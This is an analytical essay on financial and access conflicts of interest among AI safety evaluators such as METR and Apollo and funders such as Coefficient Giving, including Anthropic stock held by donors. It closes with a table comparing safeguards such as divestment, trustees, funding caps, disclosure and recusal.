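Free tokens from Anthropic do not seem to have softened METR's criticism of the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company had reported that none of them thought its model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after the company followed up with them, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. METR's May review was also critical, though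 METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times.

Barnes herself listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives," which is part of the case for counting tokens as industry support. She said that several labs provided it for research even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. A lab can end that access whenever it likes, and METR would then have to buy tokens or drop some of its research, so METR can depend on free tokens much as it would on cash.

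METR could answer most of the objection by publishing the value of each lab's tokens every year, split between testing and other research, and by paying for the tokens it uses in other research.

Other evaluators accept money openly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks clients to pay fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses in each public report whether it took funding. But a paid evaluator has an obvious reason to want repeat business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to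 become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. METR avoids the worst of this dependence by refusing cash.

### Access, which donor rules don't touch

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR made a more damaging admission than anything critics have found about tokens or stock. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It was aware that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

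METR has said that concern about labs' cooperation affected how it wrote about OpenAI. The reason was partly public-spirited, since nobody benefits if labs stop admitting investigators. This concern encourages the leniency that critics attribute to stock holdings, but Anthropic stock can't easily explain leniency toward OpenAI. METR would face the same pressure even if it refused every investor's money.

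METR deserves some credit for volunteering this conflict of interest. The public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy says METR will reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It did so here, even though some readers will presumably trust the report less as a result. The test in the policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the report less.

METR has also reduced Anthropic's control over what METR publishes. In its March review, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, and said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions. It had done this by the November review.

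OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the Hugging Face report but had no general veto over it. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies wouldn't agree, the law should compel them to after sufficiently severe incidents. Legally guaranteed access would help more than any donor rule, because a lab couldn't punish an evaluator by withdrawing it.

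### Coefficient Giving's rules for its staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the public summary of a longer internal document, requires a grantmaker who accepts a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee to disclose it. The summary doesn't mention the Anthropic stock that Coefficient's main donors gave to a nonprofit.

The policy is reasonably strict about the people it covers. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and update it at least once a year. The list includes family, close friends, former employers and mentors. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend a remedy, which can be telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant.

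Coefficient bars all staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on material nonpublic information. The rules cover individual stocks and bets on prediction markets but not index funds. The summary doesn't name the restricted companies. It describes a ban only on trading, so an employee who already had shares in a restricted company could apparently keep them.

The policy defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. Stock that belongs to a charity isn't anyone's private interest, so it would fall outside this definition even if the policy applied to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other foundations' policies have the same gap. Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* also concerns the interests of particular people, their relatives and related entities. That is usually good enough, because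 grantees such as theaters can rarely lower the value of a foundation's endowment, but Coefficient funds groups that judge a company in which its donors invested.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* comes closer to handling this kind of problem. The foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, requires staff to report liquid crypto investments above $500,000. Those with extremely high exposure may have to stay out of related decisions. But the reporting rule exempts ether, Ethereum's own currency, which is presumably the asset most staff own.

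#### Karnofsky's marriage and move to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, was a harder case for Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* gave the example of a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. That example doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic was an investment of the main donors rather than a typical grantee, but the policy's general definition of a conflict does.

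Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about the 2017 grant to OpenAI that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. It is less clear how much Karnofsky stayed out of later decisions that affected Anthropic. In 2024 he moved to a role without authority over grants. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. A spokesperson said he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, so his wife was not his direct manager.

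Leaving ended Karnofsky's formal power over grants, which is more than recusal would have done, but it couldn't undo his earlier choices about whom to hire and which groups to fund. His move also points to a weakness in Coefficient's current rules, which ask grantmakers about former employers but don't specifically mention future ones, although the request for "any other interests" could cover them. A grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may have a stronger reason to please the company than one who left it five years ago. Joe Bak-Coleman found a similar gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. Both organizations could close it by asking about job talks.

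### What stronger safeguards would change

#### Selling the stock

Selling the shares would cut the link between Anthropic's share price and safety groups' budgets, which donating them to a nonprofit did not do. It would weaken versions 1 and 2 (stock makes groups exaggerate the danger), just as Dan Hendrycks's exit from Gray Swan weakened the charge against him. It wouldn't weaken version 3, because the funder's opinion of Anthropic would stay the same.

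If Kevin Bass's figures are right, a holder who sold in early 2025 would have missed gains of about $7.2 billion. A 5% annual payout on that sum would be $360 million, 24 times what METR wanted for its three main lines of research in 2026. But nobody could have counted on those gains. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly at a price that reflects what investors expect, so selling today probably costs much less on average.

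Tallinn argues that AI stock pays off when safety work is most needed. That is a better reason to keep the stock, but it supports owning AI stock in general. A funder could get much of the same benefit by owning shares in chipmakers instead of in a lab that its grantees evaluate.

#### Diversifying

Diversifying is a milder version of selling. Suppose a foundation cuts its stake in one lab from 70% of its assets to 10%. A 30% fall in the lab's stock would then reduce the foundation's assets by 3% instead of 21%. If the foundation cut every grant in proportion, a safety group with a $3 million annual grant would lose $90,000 instead of $630,000, and hardly anyone would soften a report to avoid the smaller loss.

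A foundation that swaps Anthropic shares for an index fund has less reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. But the American stock market includes many AI companies, so the foundation still has some reason to dislike a pause that would hurt the whole industry.

#### Handing control to a trustee

An independent trustee could decide when to sell the shares without consulting the donors. This would stop a donor from timing a sale around a grantee's report, but the donor would still know what went into the trust. For this reason, American rules on blind trusts require an official to treat an original asset as a known interest until the trustee reports that it is gone or worth less than $1,000. The budget would also still rise and fall with the stock until the trustee sold the shares.

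A trustee who chose the grants would do more, because safety groups would have less reason to please the donor and the donor could no longer favor groups that like Anthropic. It is hard to find a trustee who understands AI safety and doesn't already belong to the same social circle. If the donor picks the trustee, the donor's opinions may still influence the grants.

#### Capping each funder's share

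A group could cap the share of its budget that comes from any one funder. With a 20% cap, losing a funder would cost the group at most a fifth of its income. This addresses the fear of annoying a funder, which probably influences groups more than the share price does.

The cap would sharply cut the budget of a group with few other donors. Suppose a group gets $3 million from Coefficient and $1 million from everyone else. To meet a 20% cap, it would have to cut the Coefficient grant to $250,000, and its budget would fall from $4 million to $1.25 million. A cap also achieves little if the group finds five funders who all own Anthropic stock and think alike. Barnes's old limit on gifts from lab employees was better in this respect because it applied to their combined gifts.

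#### Publishing holdings beside each paper

Disclosure costs little and doesn't require a group to give up any money. A Canadian government publication, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to flag potential conflicts when they report results. A safety group could go further and list its funders' AI holdings at the front of every policy paper. But it would need the funders' cooperation, and Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received their stock.

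Disclosure may leave the bias untouched or even increase it. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the guessers didn't discount it enough to offset the increase. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

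Safety researchers have reputations to protect, unlike the advisers in a one-off experiment, so the effect might be smaller for researchers. Publishing the holdings would still be worthwhile, because outsiders can't study the effect of the stock without knowing who has a financial stake.

#### Recusal

Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Such recusal works well when one person has a conflict, because a colleague can usually take over, but it fails when the whole organization has one. If METR's budget depended heavily on Anthropic stock, METR would have to stop evaluating Anthropic. Few other groups have the skills and access to replace it, and those that do may have the same funders.

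### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | 1. Stock makes groups lenient | 2. Stock makes groups exaggerate | 3. Funders select which groups survive | 4. Honest groups still cannot count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR refuses lab employees' gifts | Weakens it, but investors can still give | Weakens it, but investors can still give | Leaves it, and may help groups that take the money | Helps a little, though social ties remain |
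| METR takes tokens but no cash | Avoids fees, but a lab can withdraw the tokens | Little effect | Little effect | Leaves some dependence on labs |
| Coefficient's staff rules | Cover staff members' own shares, not the donated stock | Cover staff members' own shares, not the donated stock | Can remove a conflicted grantmaker, but not a shared outlook | Leave the donors' ties in place |
| Selling the stock | Removes the price motive, but not loyalty | Removes the price motive | Leaves it | Helps, though other ties remain |
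| Diversifying | Shrinks the motive to protect one lab | Shrinks the motive to help one lab | Leaves it | Helps a little |
| Trustee controls the shares | Little effect until the trustee sells | Little effect until the trustee sells | Leaves it | Helps a little |
| Trustee chooses the grants | Reduces the need to please the donor | Reduces the need to please the donor | Answers it best, if the trustee thinks independently | Helps, if outsiders trust the trustee |
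| Cap on each funder's share | Limits the cost of annoying a funder | Limits the reward for pleasing a funder | Helps only if the funders disagree | Helps, unless the funders share the same ties |
| Publishing holdings | May leave the bias or increase it | May leave the bias or increase it | Leaves it, but lets outsiders look for it | Lets outsiders judge, and may prove the critics right |
| Recusal | Works for individuals, not for a group's budget | Works for individuals, not for a group's budget | Works if one grantmaker has the conflict | Fails if the whole group has the conflict |
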